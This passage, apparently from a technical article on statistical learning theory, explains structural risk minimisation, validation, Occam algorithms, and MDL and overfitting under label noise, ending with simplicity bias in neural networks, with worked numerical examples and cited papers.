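|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.0% | 9.3% | 25.3% | 2.9% | 18.9% |
| 20 | 9.0% | 11.3% | **20.3%** | 3.6% | 12.6% |
| 40 | 7.5% | 14.3% | 21.8% | 4.5% | **12.0%** |
| 80 | 7.0% | 18.7% | 25.7% | 5.9% | 12.9% |

SRM chooses a cap of 20 bits with 1,000 examples and 40 bits with 10,000. In the smaller sample, the search can stop at 98 bits, because the penalty alone exceeds 20.3% from there upwards and SRM cannot choose a function that complex, however well it fits.

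The guarantee follows in three steps. Let g be the function with the lowest true error in any of the classes, and let K* be the lowest cap that admits it. The true error of the function that SRM returns is at most that function's total. Its total is at most g's total, because SRM minimises the total. And g's training error is at most its true error plus penalty(K*). Therefore

error of the returned function ≤ error of g + 2 × penalty(K*).

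A learner that knew K* in advance would have the same guarantee without the term for w(K*). With 10,000 examples and K* = 40, twice the penalty is 9.0 percentage points if the cap is unknown and 8.1 if it is known. Sutherland concludes that not knowing K* makes essentially no difference to the guarantee when the number of examples is large compared with the logarithm of K*.

The learner can't calculate this guarantee because it doesn't know K*, but it can calculate the total for the function it returns. In the table, a user with 10,000 examples can say with 99% confidence that the chosen function's true error is at most 12.0%. But nobody can say in advance how many examples SRM will need to reach a given error, since that depends on where g is. Sterkenburg reports that Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, whose textbook he follows, consider this a serious weakness.

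In return, SRM works with classes that are too large for the simpler method of minimising training error alone. The class of all polynomials has infinite VC dimension, but each degree has a finite one, so SRM can search all degrees and still have a guarantee for every polynomial. Sterkenburg proves that minimising training error alone can't provide such a guarantee for any class of infinite VC dimension. But if there are infinitely many inputs, the class of all functions can't be split into a sequence of classes with finite VC dimension, and no learner has a guarantee of this kind for it.

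The guarantee also depends on how we divide the functions. Take a class of 2^40 functions, and give half of the weight to a subclass of 2^20 and half to the whole class. The contribution to the bound for a perfect fit falls from 27.7 nats to 14.6 if the target is in the subclass, and rises to 28.4 if it isn't. The possible gain is much larger than the possible loss, but very few functions can be in the subclass, and the theory doesn't determine which ones to put there. Sterkenburg makes the same point about treating straight lines as a separate class within the quadratic curves.

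Few engineers calculate SRM penalties, but a standard form of regularisation comes close. A linear classifier gives each input variable a weight (here a coefficient, unrelated to w(K)), and we can cap the length of the vector of coefficients at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Sutherland shows that with this sequence, SRM comes down to minimising roughly

training loss + λ × length/√m,

where λ is a constant. Ordinary regularised logistic regression penalises the squared length instead, but as λ varies, both versions run through the same set of solutions. In practice, people usually find a good λ by trial.

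### Penalties that are too large or too small

SRM penalties come from bounds that hold for every distribution, so they are usually larger than the actual gap between training error and true error. For many classes, we also know only a loose upper bound on the VC dimension. Sutherland warns that SRM may then select functions that are too simple, and that its performance depends on how good we are at theoretical analysis.

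SRM can pass over a perfect fit to the training data when the problem has a perfect solution but we didn't assume so from the start. Suppose that with 1,000 examples, some function under an 80-bit cap fits perfectly, while the best function under a 20-bit cap has a training error of 7%. Adding the square-root penalty to the training error gives 18.7% for the 80-bit function and 18.3% for the 20-bit one, so SRM returns the imperfect function. But the bound for perfect fits would have limited the 80-bit function's error to 6.9%, even after accounting for the unknown cap. The square-root penalty is far too cautious here because it allows for the possibility that even the best function makes mistakes.

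A penalty that is too small has a more abrupt effect. Massart and Rivoirard (2025), in *Concentration inequalities and cut-off phenomena for penalized model selection*, study it for regression. The learner sees noisy measurements of a curve and approximates the curve by a sum of D fixed waves, taken in order. It picks the D that minimises

sum of squared residuals + κσ²D,

where σ² is the variance of the noise and κ sets the strength of the penalty.

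The critical value is κ = 1. A superfluous wave still fits some of the noise, which lowers the sum of squares by σ² on average. If the curve is zero everywhere, every wave is superfluous, and adding 50 lowers the sum by about 50σ². At κ = 0.8 they add 40σ² to the penalty, so including them lowers the total, and 50 more would lower it again. At κ = 1.2 they add 60σ², so including them raises the total.

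Massart and Rivoirard prove that this holds for any true curve. If κ is below 1 and the largest model is big enough, the rule almost certainly selects at least half of the available waves. If κ is above 1, the expected error is within a constant factor of the error the best D would give. In their simulation, which used 100 measurements of a curve made of three waves, the rule selected very large models when κ was below 1. The number of waves dropped sharply around κ = 1, and the rule selected exactly three when κ was 1.3 or higher.

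The best penalty is higher than the critical one. Mallows' C_p, the classic choice for this problem, uses κ = 2. An unnecessary wave lowers the sum of squares by σ² and raises the true error by σ², so the penalty has to make up for both. The sudden change in model size at the critical penalty is visible in real data, so a user who doesn't know σ² can calibrate the penalty by lowering it until the selected model becomes huge and inferring σ² from the point where that happens.

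A weak penalty doesn't cause this problem when the labels are correct and the class contains the target. No function can have a training error below zero, so even a tiny penalty makes the learner choose the lowest cap that permits a perfect fit.

### Validation and cross-validation

The usual alternative to a penalty is to test each cap on data the learner hasn't used. We set aside part of the labelled examples as a validation set, train on the rest once for every cap, and keep the function with the lowest validation error. Sutherland describes this as the practical solution in most cases.

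Its guarantee has the same form as SRM's, but the complexity of the classes drops out. Suppose we have 10,000 examples, train on 8,000 of them with each of 128 caps, and validate the resulting 128 functions on the other 2,000. By Hoeffding's inequality, with 99% confidence every validation error is within

√(ln(2 × 128/0.01)/(2 × 2,000)) = 5.0 percentage points

of the true error. This is true whether the functions come from classes of ten bits or a million bits, because only 128 functions take part in the final comparison. The SRM penalty for a class of a million bits would be almost 600%, which says nothing about the error.

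Validation therefore works for models whose complexity nobody can measure well, and Sutherland likes that it works "whether we're smart or not". It also adapts automatically when the problem is easier than the worst case, because it measures the error on the actual distribution.

Penalties have the advantage of using all the data for training, which matters most in small samples. In the example with 100 correct labels and a 40-bit target, not knowing the cap raises the limit on the error from 32% to 40%. Holding out 20 examples would raise it by the same amount, because only 80 would remain for training. A validation set of 20 also gives an unreliable estimate of the error. If a function's true error is 20%, its error on 20 examples typically differs from that by about nine percentage points. With plenty of data neither problem is serious, and Sterkenburg accepts that validation may then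 be preferable to a built-in penalty.

The chosen function's validation error also tends to understate its true error, because the lowest of 128 measurements is probably low partly by luck. An unbiased estimate requires a third set of examples, the test set, used only to evaluate the chosen function. With 1,000 test examples, the measured error is within 5.1 percentage points of the true error with 99% confidence.

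Cross-validation wastes less data. In its common tenfold version, we divide the examples into ten parts, train on nine and measure the error on the tenth. We repeat this until each part has been the test part once, and average the ten errors. After doing this for every cap, we train once more on all the examples, using the cap with the lowest average error. Every example is used for both training and testing, but the learner has to train ten times for each cap.

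The theory behind cross-validation is weaker. The ten measurements aren't independent, because any two training sets share eight of their nine parts, so Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply to the average of the measurements. Sterkenburg notes that theorists don't understand the method well and that it is unclear whether it has guarantees like SRM's. This gap in the proofs doesn't show that cross-validation chooses worse caps.

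### When the weights are in the wrong place

Pour and Ben-David (2025), in *A Novel Data-Dependent Learning Paradigm for Large Hypothesis Classes*, object that SRM relies too much on weights that someone has to choose before seeing the data. Because the weights sum to at most 1, some classes in an infinite sequence must have extremely small weights. If the only good function is in such a class, its penalty can be so high that SRM selects a simple function that is hardly better than guessing.

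They prove that this can go as badly as possible. They construct a sequence of classes with VC dimensions 1, 2, 3 and so on. For any sample size, there is a distribution on which a standard SRM learner almost certainly has an error of exactly one half. Their own learner has an error close to zero on the same distribution if the sample is large.

The faster the weights fall, the sooner they cause trouble. With 100 examples, the weight term alone pushes the Hoeffding penalty above 50% once ln(1/w(K)) exceeds 50. Weights of 2^(−K) reach this point at K = 73, but weights of 6/(π²K²) only at about the 56-billionth class. The result doesn't contradict SRM's guarantee, because Pour and Ben-David choose the bad distribution after fixing the sample size. If we keep that distribution and collect more data, the penalty shrinks and SRM eventually finds the good class.

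Their alternative replaces the weights with a count. Two classes may differ in general and yet allow exactly the same labellings of the inputs in the sample, in which case the data can't distinguish them. Let τ be the largest number of distinguishable classes on any sample of 2m inputs. Leaving out constants, Pour and Ben-David's learner has an error of at most

error of the best function in H + √(((VC(H) + ln τ) × (ln m)² + ln(1/δ))/m)

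for every class H in the collection, where VC(H) is its VC dimension. The term for τ is the same for all classes, so a good class doesn't suffer for coming late in the sequence.

The learner does this by a kind of internal validation. It trains a predictor for each class on each of various subsets of the training data and measures the errors on the examples left out. It then picks the predictor that best combines low error with a small subset. A class counts as simple if a few examples are enough to predict the rest, whatever its VC dimension. A second version of the guarantee replaces the worst-case VC dimension with one measured on typical samples, which can be finite even if the worst case is infinite.

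This removes the need for weights, but the guarantee is useful only if τ grows slowly with the sample, and someone still has to decide how to group the functions into classes. The factor (ln m)² under the square root, which is about 85 for 10,000 examples, makes the limit looser. Going through subsets is also slow, since 100 examples have about 17 trillion subsets of size ten.

The objection matters little for a complexity cap on Boolean functions. If there are only 128 possible caps, equal weights give each a penalty of 4.9 nats, so no class has a tiny weight. The count τ can't exceed 128 either, so ln τ is also at most 4.9. The alternative is more useful for long or continuous families of classes, where nobody knows which part to favour.

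### Finding a simple function that fits

All of these methods assume that the learner can find the best function under a given cap. Listing every function soon becomes impossible, because a cap of 40 bits already allows about a trillion. Better algorithms exist for some classes, but Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues note in *Learnability and the Vapnik-Chervonenkis Dimension* (1989) that finding the simplest function that fits the data is NP-hard in general, so nobody knows an efficient method.

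Fortunately, the learner doesn't need the simplest function. *Occam's razor* (1987), an earlier paper by Blumer and three co-authors, showed that an efficient method of finding a nearly simplest function that fits is enough for efficient learning. Such a method is called an Occam algorithm. A textbook chapter also titled *Occam's Razor* gives the exact condition. Let n be the number of bits in an input, s the length of the target's shortest description, and α ≥ 0 and β < 1 two constants. Given any m correctly labelled examples, the algorithm must return a function that fits them all and has a description of at most

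(n × s)^α × m^β bits.

The theorem states that the function has an error of at most ε on fresh draws, with probability at least 1 − δ, if

m ≥ a × [(1/ε) × ln(1/δ) + ((n × s)^α/ε)^(1/(1−β))],

where a is a constant. If the algorithm runs in polynomial time, it is then also an efficient PAC learner.

The proof needs only the bound for a single class. The algorithm returns one of at most about 2^L functions, where L is the permitted length, so the error is at most about (L ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m. Because β is below 1, L grows more slowly than m, so this bound goes to zero as m grows.

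The permitted length can be far greater than s, but the function's description must be much shorter than the list of labels it reproduces for the bound to be useful. For example, with inputs of 50 bits, a target of 20 bits, α = 1 and β = 1/2, the limit is 1,000 × √m bits. With a million examples, the function may take up a million bits, as many as the labels themselves, and the bound guarantees nothing useful. With 100 million examples, it may take up 10 million bits, a tenth as many as the labels, and its error is at most 7%.

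The condition β < 1 excludes learners that only memorise. A table of all the training examples uses n + 1 bits per example, so its length grows in proportion to m, and it predicts nothing about other inputs. Values of β just below 1 are allowed, but the learner then needs many more examples to reduce ε. Halving ε takes about four times as many examples if β = 1/2, and about 1,000 times as many if β = 0.9.

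The chapter shows how this works for conjunctions, functions that return 1 exactly when every condition on a list holds. Suppose inputs have 1,000 bits and the target has five conditions, such as "bit 17 is 1" or "bit 402 is 0". The learner starts with all 2,000 possible conditions and crosses out each one that fails for some training input with label 1. The remaining conditions together fit the data, but hundreds of them may be unnecessary.

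The learner then looks for a short list of these conditions that excludes every training input with label 0. Finding the shortest list is NP-hard, so the learner uses a greedy method that repeatedly adds the condition that excludes the most remaining inputs. The five true conditions together exclude all the inputs with label 0, so at each step some condition excludes at least a fifth of those that remain. If there are at most 1,000 such inputs, 31 steps are enough, because 1,000 × 0.8^31 is less than 1. The table gives the limits on the error for δ = 0.01.

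| List of conditions | 1,000 examples | 10,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| all that remain after crossing out | 110% | 11% |
| greedy (at most 31 or 42) | 24% | 3.2% |
| shortest (at most 5) | 4.3% | 0.4% |

The greedy list has a limit between six and eight times as high as the shortest, but an ordinary computer can find it quickly.

For some classes, finding even a roughly simplest hypothesis is hard. A finite automaton is a machine that reads a string one symbol at a time, moves between a fixed number of states, and then accepts or rejects the string. *The Minimum Consistent DFA Problem Cannot be Approximated within any Polynomial* (Pitt and Warmuth, 1989) shows that if the smallest automaton that fits a set of labelled strings has N states, no efficient algorithm can guarantee finding one with at most N² states, or N³, or any other fixed power of N, unless P = NP, which would mean that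 every NP-complete problem has an efficient solution. An efficient learner for automata would therefore sometimes have to return one far larger than the smallest that fits. This doesn't rule out such a learner, since the 1987 theorem shows only that an Occam algorithm is sufficient for learning.

Board and Pitt proved in *On the necessity of Occam algorithms* that many classes with an efficient PAC learner must also have an Occam algorithm. As Keinath-Esmail and Louis explain, the result applies to classes closed under exception lists, meaning that a function in the class with a short list of exceptions added is still in the class. The learner finds a function that is right on most of the sample, and the list corrects the rest. If the mistakes are few enough, the function and its list together are still much shorter than the labels. Board and Pitt's version also lets the permitted length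 depend on δ, which the original definition doesn't allow. *On the equivalence of Occam algorithms* (2023) removes this dependence.

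## What changes when the labels are noisy?

Raising the cap until some function fits the data perfectly is a sound rule if every training label is correct. If some labels are wrong, even the target function fails to fit the data perfectly, and any function that does fit must reproduce the wrong labels. The lowest cap that allows a perfect fit is then well above the cap that gives the best predictions.

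### The cost of fitting flipped labels

Suppose a target function of 20 bits labels 100 training inputs, and ten of the labels then flip at random. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten inputs out of 100, so it takes about 44 bits to specify which labels flipped. A function that fits the noisy data has to contain this information as well as the target's rule, so zero training error usually requires a cap of about 64 bits. A cap of 20 bits is enough to include the target, which has a training error of 10% but predicts the correct label for every input. The extra 44 bits contain no information about other inputs.

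The difference can be larger on the LZ scale, because each changed label in a repetitive string adds several points. In bits there is a ceiling, because once the target's complexity K_t exceeds about 56 bits, listing all 100 labels is shorter than describing the target and its exceptions.

The target stays the same as the sample grows, but the number of mistakes increases. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the cost per example approaches the binary entropy

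H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is 0.469 bits for p = 10%.

| Training examples | Flipped labels | Bits to name them | Cap for a perfect fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 44 | about 64 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 464 | about 484 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 4,684 | about 4,704 |

A learner that must fit the training data perfectly therefore has to keep raising its cap as it collects more data. SRM weighs training error against a penalty, so it does not have to. With 100 examples and δ = 0.01, going from 20 to 64 bits would lower the training error by 10 percentage points but raise the penalty by 18.

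From here on, generalisation error means error on fresh draws whose labels are as noisy as the training labels. If 10% of labels are flipped at random, the target has an error of 10%, and no function can do better. A function that disagrees with the target on a fraction q of inputs has an error of 10% + 0.8q.

### A rule that counts both kinds of bits

Zhu and Srebro (2025), in *Quantifying Overfitting along the Regularization Path for Two-Part-Code MDL in Supervised Classification*, analyse a learner that measures complexity and training mistakes in the same unit. It returns the function h that minimises

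λ × (bits to describe h) + (bits to say which training labels h gets wrong).

The first number comes from a prior over functions, with a function h of weight P(h) taking log₂(1/P(h)) bits. The second is about m × H(training error) bits for m examples. The learner considers only functions that get at least half of the training labels right. With λ = 1, this is a standard version of the minimum description length (MDL) rule, which minimises the length of a message containing a model and its corrections, as in Marty and colleagues' compression argument.

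The 20-bit target with ten flipped labels shows what λ does:

| λ | Target (20 bits, ten mistakes) | Perfect fit (64 bits, no mistakes) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 + 44 = 54 | 32 |
| 1 | 20 + 44 = 64 | 64 |
| 2 | 40 + 44 = 84 | 128 |

At λ = 1, leaving the mistakes uncorrected scores the same on the learner's objective as building them into the function. Below 1, building them in scores better.

Zhu and Srebro ask how bad the result can be with unlimited data. Let L* be the error of a reference function that has a positive weight in the prior, such as the target. For λ ≤ 1, they prove that the worst-case limiting error is exactly

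1 − 2^(−H(L*)/λ).

For λ > 1 there is a longer formula. With L* = 10%, the two formulas give these values:

| λ | Worst-case limiting error |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 73% |
| 0.5 | 48% |
| 1 | 28% |
| 2 | 17% |
| 10 | 11% |

The formula for λ ≤ 1 follows from a simple example. Each input is an endless string of bits, and each function returns one of these bits. The first bit differs from the label in 10% of cases, and the function that returns it is the good one. Every other bit differs from the label in 25% of cases, independently of the rest given the label. A bad function fits all m training labels with probability 0.75^m, so with 1,000 examples the learner must search about 10^125 bad functions to find one that fits by luck. Naming this function takes about 415 bits, plus about 17 to state the length of its number. Naming the good function takes only 3 bits, but naming its 100 or so mistakes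 takes another 464. At λ = 1 the learner therefore picks the bad function, which takes 432 bits in total against 467 for the good one, and the difference grows with more data.

In general, a function with error L' that fits by luck takes log₂(1/(1 − L')) bits per example to describe. It beats the good function in the long run if λ times this length is below H(L*), and solving for L' gives the formula. No prior can make the descriptions of lucky fits much shorter, because at most 2^B functions can have descriptions of B bits. For λ > 1, the most dangerous competitor makes a few training mistakes, but fewer than we would expect from its true error.

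*Overfitting and Generalizing with (PAC) Bayesian Prediction in Noisy Binary Classification* (2026) finds the same worst-case limits for PAC-Bayes rules, which return a probability distribution over functions instead of a single function.

### Too little and too much weight on simplicity

*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* (2022) classifies what happens when a learner fits noise. Overfitting is benign if the error still approaches the best possible value, catastrophic if the predictions end up no better than chance, and tempered if the result lies in between. With a fixed λ of 1 or more, overfitting is tempered at worst. Below 1, the worst case is tempered only if λ is greater than H(L*). With 10% noise, H(L*) is 0.469, and at that λ the limiting error can reach 50%.

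If λ goes to zero, the learner eventually prefers any perfect fit to any imperfect one, however long the perfect fit's description. A function that is wrong on 90% of new examples fits each training example with probability 0.1, so specifying one that fits them all takes 3.3 bits per example. This is seven times the number of bits needed to list the good function's mistakes, so the learner can choose the bad function once λ is below 0.14. Zhu and Srebro prove that the limiting error can come arbitrarily close to 100%.

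To get rid of the excess error, λ has to grow with the sample. Leaving out constants and a smaller term, their bound on the excess is

1/λ + λ × (bits to describe the reference function + log₂ m)/m.

The first term is the harm from overfitting, which remains under any fixed λ, and the second is the harm from favouring simplicity too strongly. They are equal when λ is the square root of the ratio of m to the number of bits in the brackets. For a 20-bit reference function, this λ is about 17 with 10,000 examples and 158 with a million. The excess then shrinks roughly as 1/√m. SRM behaves similarly, because minimising training error plus √(bits/m) is the same as minimising the number of mistakes plus √m × √bits.

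If λ grows as fast as m, the data may never affect which function the learner returns. Suppose there are only two functions, a bad one with weight 0.9 and a good one with weight 0.1. The good function's description is 3.2 bits longer. With λ = 10m, this difference is multiplied to 32m bits, while identifying the training examples a function gets wrong never takes more than m bits. The learner therefore returns the bad function however much evidence there is against it, and its error can be close to 50%. The proofs show that growth slower than m/log m works and that growth faster than 10m can fail, but the range in between is an open question.

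### Why the standard rule can fail

*Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* (Grünwald and Langford, 2004) had already proved that the rule with λ = 1 can stay worse than the best function in its class however much data it gets. In the paper's example, the bad functions are right on all easy examples and random on hard ones. For a bad function to have error L', a share 2L' of the examples must be hard, and specifying one that happens to fit the data takes one bit per hard example. The rule therefore picks a bad function if 2L' is below H(L*), so its error can be as high as H(L*)/2. With L* = 10% this is 23%, compared with the exact worst case of 28%. The gap between H(L*)/2 and L* is largest at L* = 20%, where it is 16 percentage points.

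A Bayesian learner that takes a weighted vote among all the functions also fails on this example. Grünwald and Langford prove that the share of mistakes this learner makes as the data come in is at most H(L*).

The cause is the wrong assumption that every label has the same chance of being wrong, whatever the input. The code for the mistakes is efficient if this is true, but in the examples above it is false, because the bits that the good function ignores also contain information about the label. If the noise is random in this way, a classical result shows that the rule with λ = 1 does converge to the best function for any given prior and data source. However, no sample size is large enough for all priors and sources at once. Zhu and Srebro note that the guarantee covering all of them together has a limit of 2L*(1 − L*), or 18% for 10% noise.

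The failure also requires infinitely many functions. Under a fixed cap on complexity, a worse function can save only a limited number of bits by having a shorter description, while the penalty for its extra mistakes keeps growing with the sample. The rule therefore eventually finds the best function under the cap, though it may need a lot of data. The error also depends on the prior. In Grünwald and Langford's example, the weight of the k-th function falls roughly as 1/k. If it falls as 1/k², every description is twice as long, which has a similar effect to doubling λ, and their argument gives an error of 12% instead of 23%.

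### When a perfect fit does limited harm

These worst cases allow any prior. Even a learner that always fits its data perfectly does much better with some natural measures of complexity. *Interpolation Learning With Minimum Description Length* (Manoj and Srebro, 2023) studies a learner that returns the shortest computer program that fits all the training labels, including the wrong ones.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 training examples have flipped labels, and 30 bits of each input are enough to tell the examples apart. A program could contain the target's rule and a list of the 100 exceptions, and the list would take about 3,000 bits. New inputs would almost never match the list, so the program's error on them would stay close to 10%.

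But a much shorter program also fits. Imagine functions that return 1 on a random 10% of all inputs. The chance that such a function returns 1 on exactly the 100 flipped examples and 0 on the other 900 is 2^(−469). In a numbered collection of somewhat more than 2^469 such functions, at least one is therefore likely to match. The program only has to store that function's number, which takes about 469 bits plus a few dozen, and reverse the target's answer wherever the function returns 1. This fits every training label, but it also reverses about 10% of the answers on new inputs. The program is then wrong if it reverses a correct answer or if it leaves one that doesn't match a flipped label, so its error is

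0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 18%.

Manoj and Srebro prove that if labels are flipped at random with probability L*, the error of the shortest program converges to exactly 2L*(1 − L*). Recording the flips alone takes H(L*) bits per example, so a program that is hardly longer than this is too short to also store which inputs were in the training set, and must process new inputs the same way as old ones.

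If the noise depends on the input, the paper proves an upper limit of 1 − 2^(−H(L*)) on the shortest program's error. The PAC bound for perfect fits gives the same limit when the class grows by H(L*) bits with every example. The paper leaves open whether the error can ever exceed 2L*(1 − L*).

| Wrong labels | Best possible error | Shortest program, random flips | Upper limit for any noise |
|---|---|---|---|
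| 5% | 5% | 9.5% | 18% |
| 10% | 10% | 18% | 28% |
| 20% | 20% | 32% | 39% |
| 40% | 40% | 48% | 49% |

Noise therefore increases the error of a learner that stops at the shortest program length that allows a perfect fit, but only up to a known limit. Requiring a perfect fit amounts to setting λ to zero, which can be catastrophic with other priors. The harm is limited for programs because they can always combine a good function with corrections for the noisy labels, at H(L*) bits per example. In Zhu and Srebro's example, each function returns a single input bit, so the class contains no corrected version of the good one, and the learner has to keep searching until a bad one fits by luck.

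Nobody can compute the shortest program, and the short program in the proof would take far too long to run. Harel, Hoza and colleagues (2024), in *Provable Tempered Overfitting of Minimal Nets and Typical Nets*, prove similar results for neural networks whose connection weights are all 0 or 1. They combine a copy of the target network with a part that memorises the flips. For large samples, the memorising part needs about as many weights as the list of flips has bits. The smallest network that fits the data then has the same limiting error as the shortest program, 2L*(1 − L*) for random flips. A network with weights picked at random from all settings that fit the data also has this limiting error, even if it is much larger than necessary.

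The conditions are restrictive. The networks need at least 16 layers, and the theorem for random weights also requires layers wider than about the three-quarter power of the number of examples. The sample must be large compared with the square of the input length, yet small enough that inputs rarely repeat. *Deep lifts* (2026) reports a similar result for randomly drawn networks in regression, when an adversary changes some labels by a limited amount. Its error bound has a floor that rises with the share of changed labels.

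*Benign, Tempered, or Catastrophic* reports experiments suggesting that practical networks also overfit in the tempered way. But a tempered loss of accuracy can still be worth avoiding. *What Interpolators Store and What They Express* tested sums of decision trees, adding one tree per round, on 1,024 examples with 20% label noise. Stopping early and giving each tree less influence led to one-fifth the excess error of training for all 200 rounds at full strength. The same pattern appeared on four real datasets with 20% added noise. Without added noise, longer training was better on two datasets with nearly clean labels, but worse on two whose labels were already noisy.

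### Noise in the inputs

Noise can also affect the inputs while the labels stay correct. For example, someone might label a fish correctly before a camera distorts its photograph. The best predictor for noisy inputs can then be simpler than the target.

Suppose a target returns 1 only when three input bits are all 1, and each bit flips with probability 25% before the learner sees it. If the learner sees 111, the original was 111 with probability 0.75³ = 42%, so 0 is the better guess, as it is for every other input. "Always 0" is wrong on 12.5% of noisy examples, while the target applied to the same noisy inputs is wrong on 14.5%. A learner that minimises its error on noisy data should therefore prefer the constant function, even with unlimited data and no cap on complexity. On clean inputs, the constant function is still wrong on 12.5% of examples, while the target makes no mistakes.

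Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Trapped by simplicity*, show that this is typical. They measure complexity by sensitivity, the average number of input bits that would change the function's answer if flipped. For a random function of many bits, this is half of the bits. The best predictor for noisy inputs is less sensitive on average:

| Chance that a bit flips | Sensitivity of the best predictor |
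|---|---|
| 0% | 50% of the bits |
| 10% | 43% |
| 20% | 34% |
| 30% | 24% |

There are exceptions. For parity, and for the majority vote of an odd number of bits, the target itself is the best predictor at any flip rate below one half. Peters and colleagues also found a function of six bits for which the best predictor is more sensitive than the target.

Transformers, the type of network behind current language models, were trained on noisy inputs and tested on clean ones. On sparse majority functions, which depend on only three or five of 20 to 50 bits, the median transformer did better at modest noise levels than the best of 300 LSTMs, an older type of network. But on 3,200 random functions that depended on five to seven of ten bits, transformers usually failed to learn the target, even though they came close to the best possible accuracy on noisy data. These tests used 5,000 training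 examples and flip rates of up to 30%. The transformers succeeded only when the target was nearly as accurate and nearly as simple as the best predictor.

This doesn't prove that a preference for simple functions was the cause, because the best predictor was usually more accurate on noisy data too. Peters and colleagues therefore looked for a target with almost no such difference in accuracy. They chose a function of eight bits that returns 1 only when three or four of them are 1. With 20% flips, the best predictor also returns 1 when two of them are 1. By direct calculation, its error is only 0.4 percentage points lower than the target's, and its sensitivity is 2.6 bits instead of 3.5. Transformers still converged on the simpler function. When the researchers added a term to the training objective that rewarded sensitivity, transformers learned the target, but only when the term's strength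 was within a narrow range. The same term didn't help on another target, for which the best predictor was much more accurate than the target on noisy inputs.

These effects require a lot of noise. In the experiments with random functions, the target was usually its own best predictor at flip rates below about 10%. The flips were independent, and correlated flips could make the best predictor more sensitive instead of less.

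### Parity with wrong labels

For parity, noise in the inputs has the same effect as noise in the labels, because flipping an odd number of bits changes the parity. If parity depends on four bits and each has a 10% chance of flipping, the label disagrees with the parity of the noisy input 29.5% of the time, whatever that input is.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, studied parity with noisy labels in more than 50,000 training runs. Half of the input bits counted towards the parity, and the network had to learn which ones. Labels were correct with a probability between 60% and 100%, and training sets ranged from 2,400 to 240,000 examples. In this task, learning the rule takes far less information than memorising the wrong labels. With 16 input bits, specifying which eight count takes 14 bits, while specifying which of 8,000 labels are wrong takes about 3,750 bits if 10% are wrong.

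Paren compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a simple kind of neural network, and tested both on clean labels. MLPs often memorised the noisy labels and predicted poorly. Transformers tended to learn the parity instead, especially with larger training sets. But transformers had more trouble with parities of many bits, on which MLPs kept improving with more data.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of network design, because the transformers had about 35 times as many parameters as the MLPs. Paren also trained the transformers with weight decay and dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training. Both methods discourage memorisation, and the MLPs had neither.

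A network may also fail to fit its data because training is too slow, which has nothing to do with noise or a preference for simple functions. A transformer trained on 80,000 correctly labelled 18-bit examples got only 50.6% of the training labels right after 10,000 steps. With 100,000 steps, it got every training and test label right.

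## Why do neural networks generalise without a cap?

A large enough neural network can represent every function on a small set of inputs, so its cap is effectively at the maximum. A uniform learner with that cap gets half of the unseen labels wrong, but networks often do much better. One explanation is that they strongly favour simple functions among those that fit the data. Mingard and colleagues tested this by running the K-learner experiment with networks whose preference for simple functions they could weaken.

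### Capped networks

The networks had seven inputs, ten hidden layers of 40 units each and one output, whose sign determined the label. Each unit computed a weighted sum of its inputs and passed it through tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. Training started from random weights, and a parameter σ_w set how widely they were spread around zero.

With σ_w = 1, a network with random weights tends to give similar outputs for similar inputs. With σ_w = 8 it is in a chaotic regime, where small differences between inputs grow from layer to layer, so changing a single input bit can easily change the output. Mingard and colleagues show that in the limit of infinitely many, infinitely wide layers and an infinite σ_w, all functions become equally likely. Raising σ_w therefore moves a network towards the uniform learner without changing which functions it can express. Networks with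 ReLU units, a more common type, don't have a chaotic regime, and σ_w barely affects how likely they are to express each function.

The researchers trained thousands of networks on 100 of the 128 inputs, starting each from different random weights and training it until it predicted every training label correctly. They then discarded the networks whose functions had an LZ complexity above K_M, so the cap did not affect training.

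For caps K_M above the target's complexity K_t, the average error of the σ_w = 1 networks hardly changed with K_M, while the error of the σ_w = 8 networks could be as large as the uniform learner's. But in the main plot, no σ_w = 1 network ended with a complexity above about 70, and no σ_w = 8 network ended below it. Caps above 70 therefore discard none of the σ_w = 1 networks, so their average error can't change in that range. Only caps between K_t and 70 test whether access to more complex functions increases their error.

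Another experiment used no cap and only 64 training inputs, with 1,000 runs for each target. The function that the σ_w = 1 networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target, while the σ_w = 8 networks typically learned more complex functions than the target. The σ_w = 1 networks had much lower error on simple targets, but this advantage shrank as the targets became more complex.

### The prior over functions

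The two kinds of network already differ before training. Let P(f) be the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f. Mingard and colleagues estimated this prior over functions from 10^8 random networks for each σ_w.

With σ_w = 1, P(f) falls roughly as 2^(−K), where K is the function's complexity. Mingard and colleagues found that P(f) closely follows Zipf's law, under which the function of rank r has a probability of about 1/(89r). The most common function then comes up about 1% of the time. If all 2^128 functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10^(−39).

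As complexity K increases, the probability P(f) of each function falls about as fast as the number of functions grows, so P(K), the total probability of all functions with complexity K, is nearly constant.

Algorithmic information theory has a similar result for computer programs. If we choose the bits of a program by tossing a coin, the program outputs a given string with probability of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program for that string. This result doesn't apply directly to networks of fixed size, because they can't run arbitrary programs, but Mingard and colleagues use a looser bound inspired by it.

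Another part of the explanation is that many settings of the weights compute the same function. If a function needs only a few units, the other weights in a wide network can vary relatively freely without changing it. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland's *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites a proof by Buzaglo and colleagues that functions computable by much narrower networks take up disproportionately large regions of a wide network's parameter space. It adds that nobody has yet shown whether this bias extends to all short programs.

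The bound only limits how common a function can be, so some simple functions may be rare. For example, random five-bit networks never produced the repeated 1001. After training, the five-bit σ_w = 1 networks generalised worse on it than on the equally complex repeated 0011, and they did worse than chance on parity. With seven bits, they did well on both.

### When the preference is too weak

The σ_w = 8 networks also favour simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10^25 times as likely as the average function. They extrapolated this figure, because functions with a probability of about 3 × 10^(−14) are far too rare to appear in 10^8 samples.

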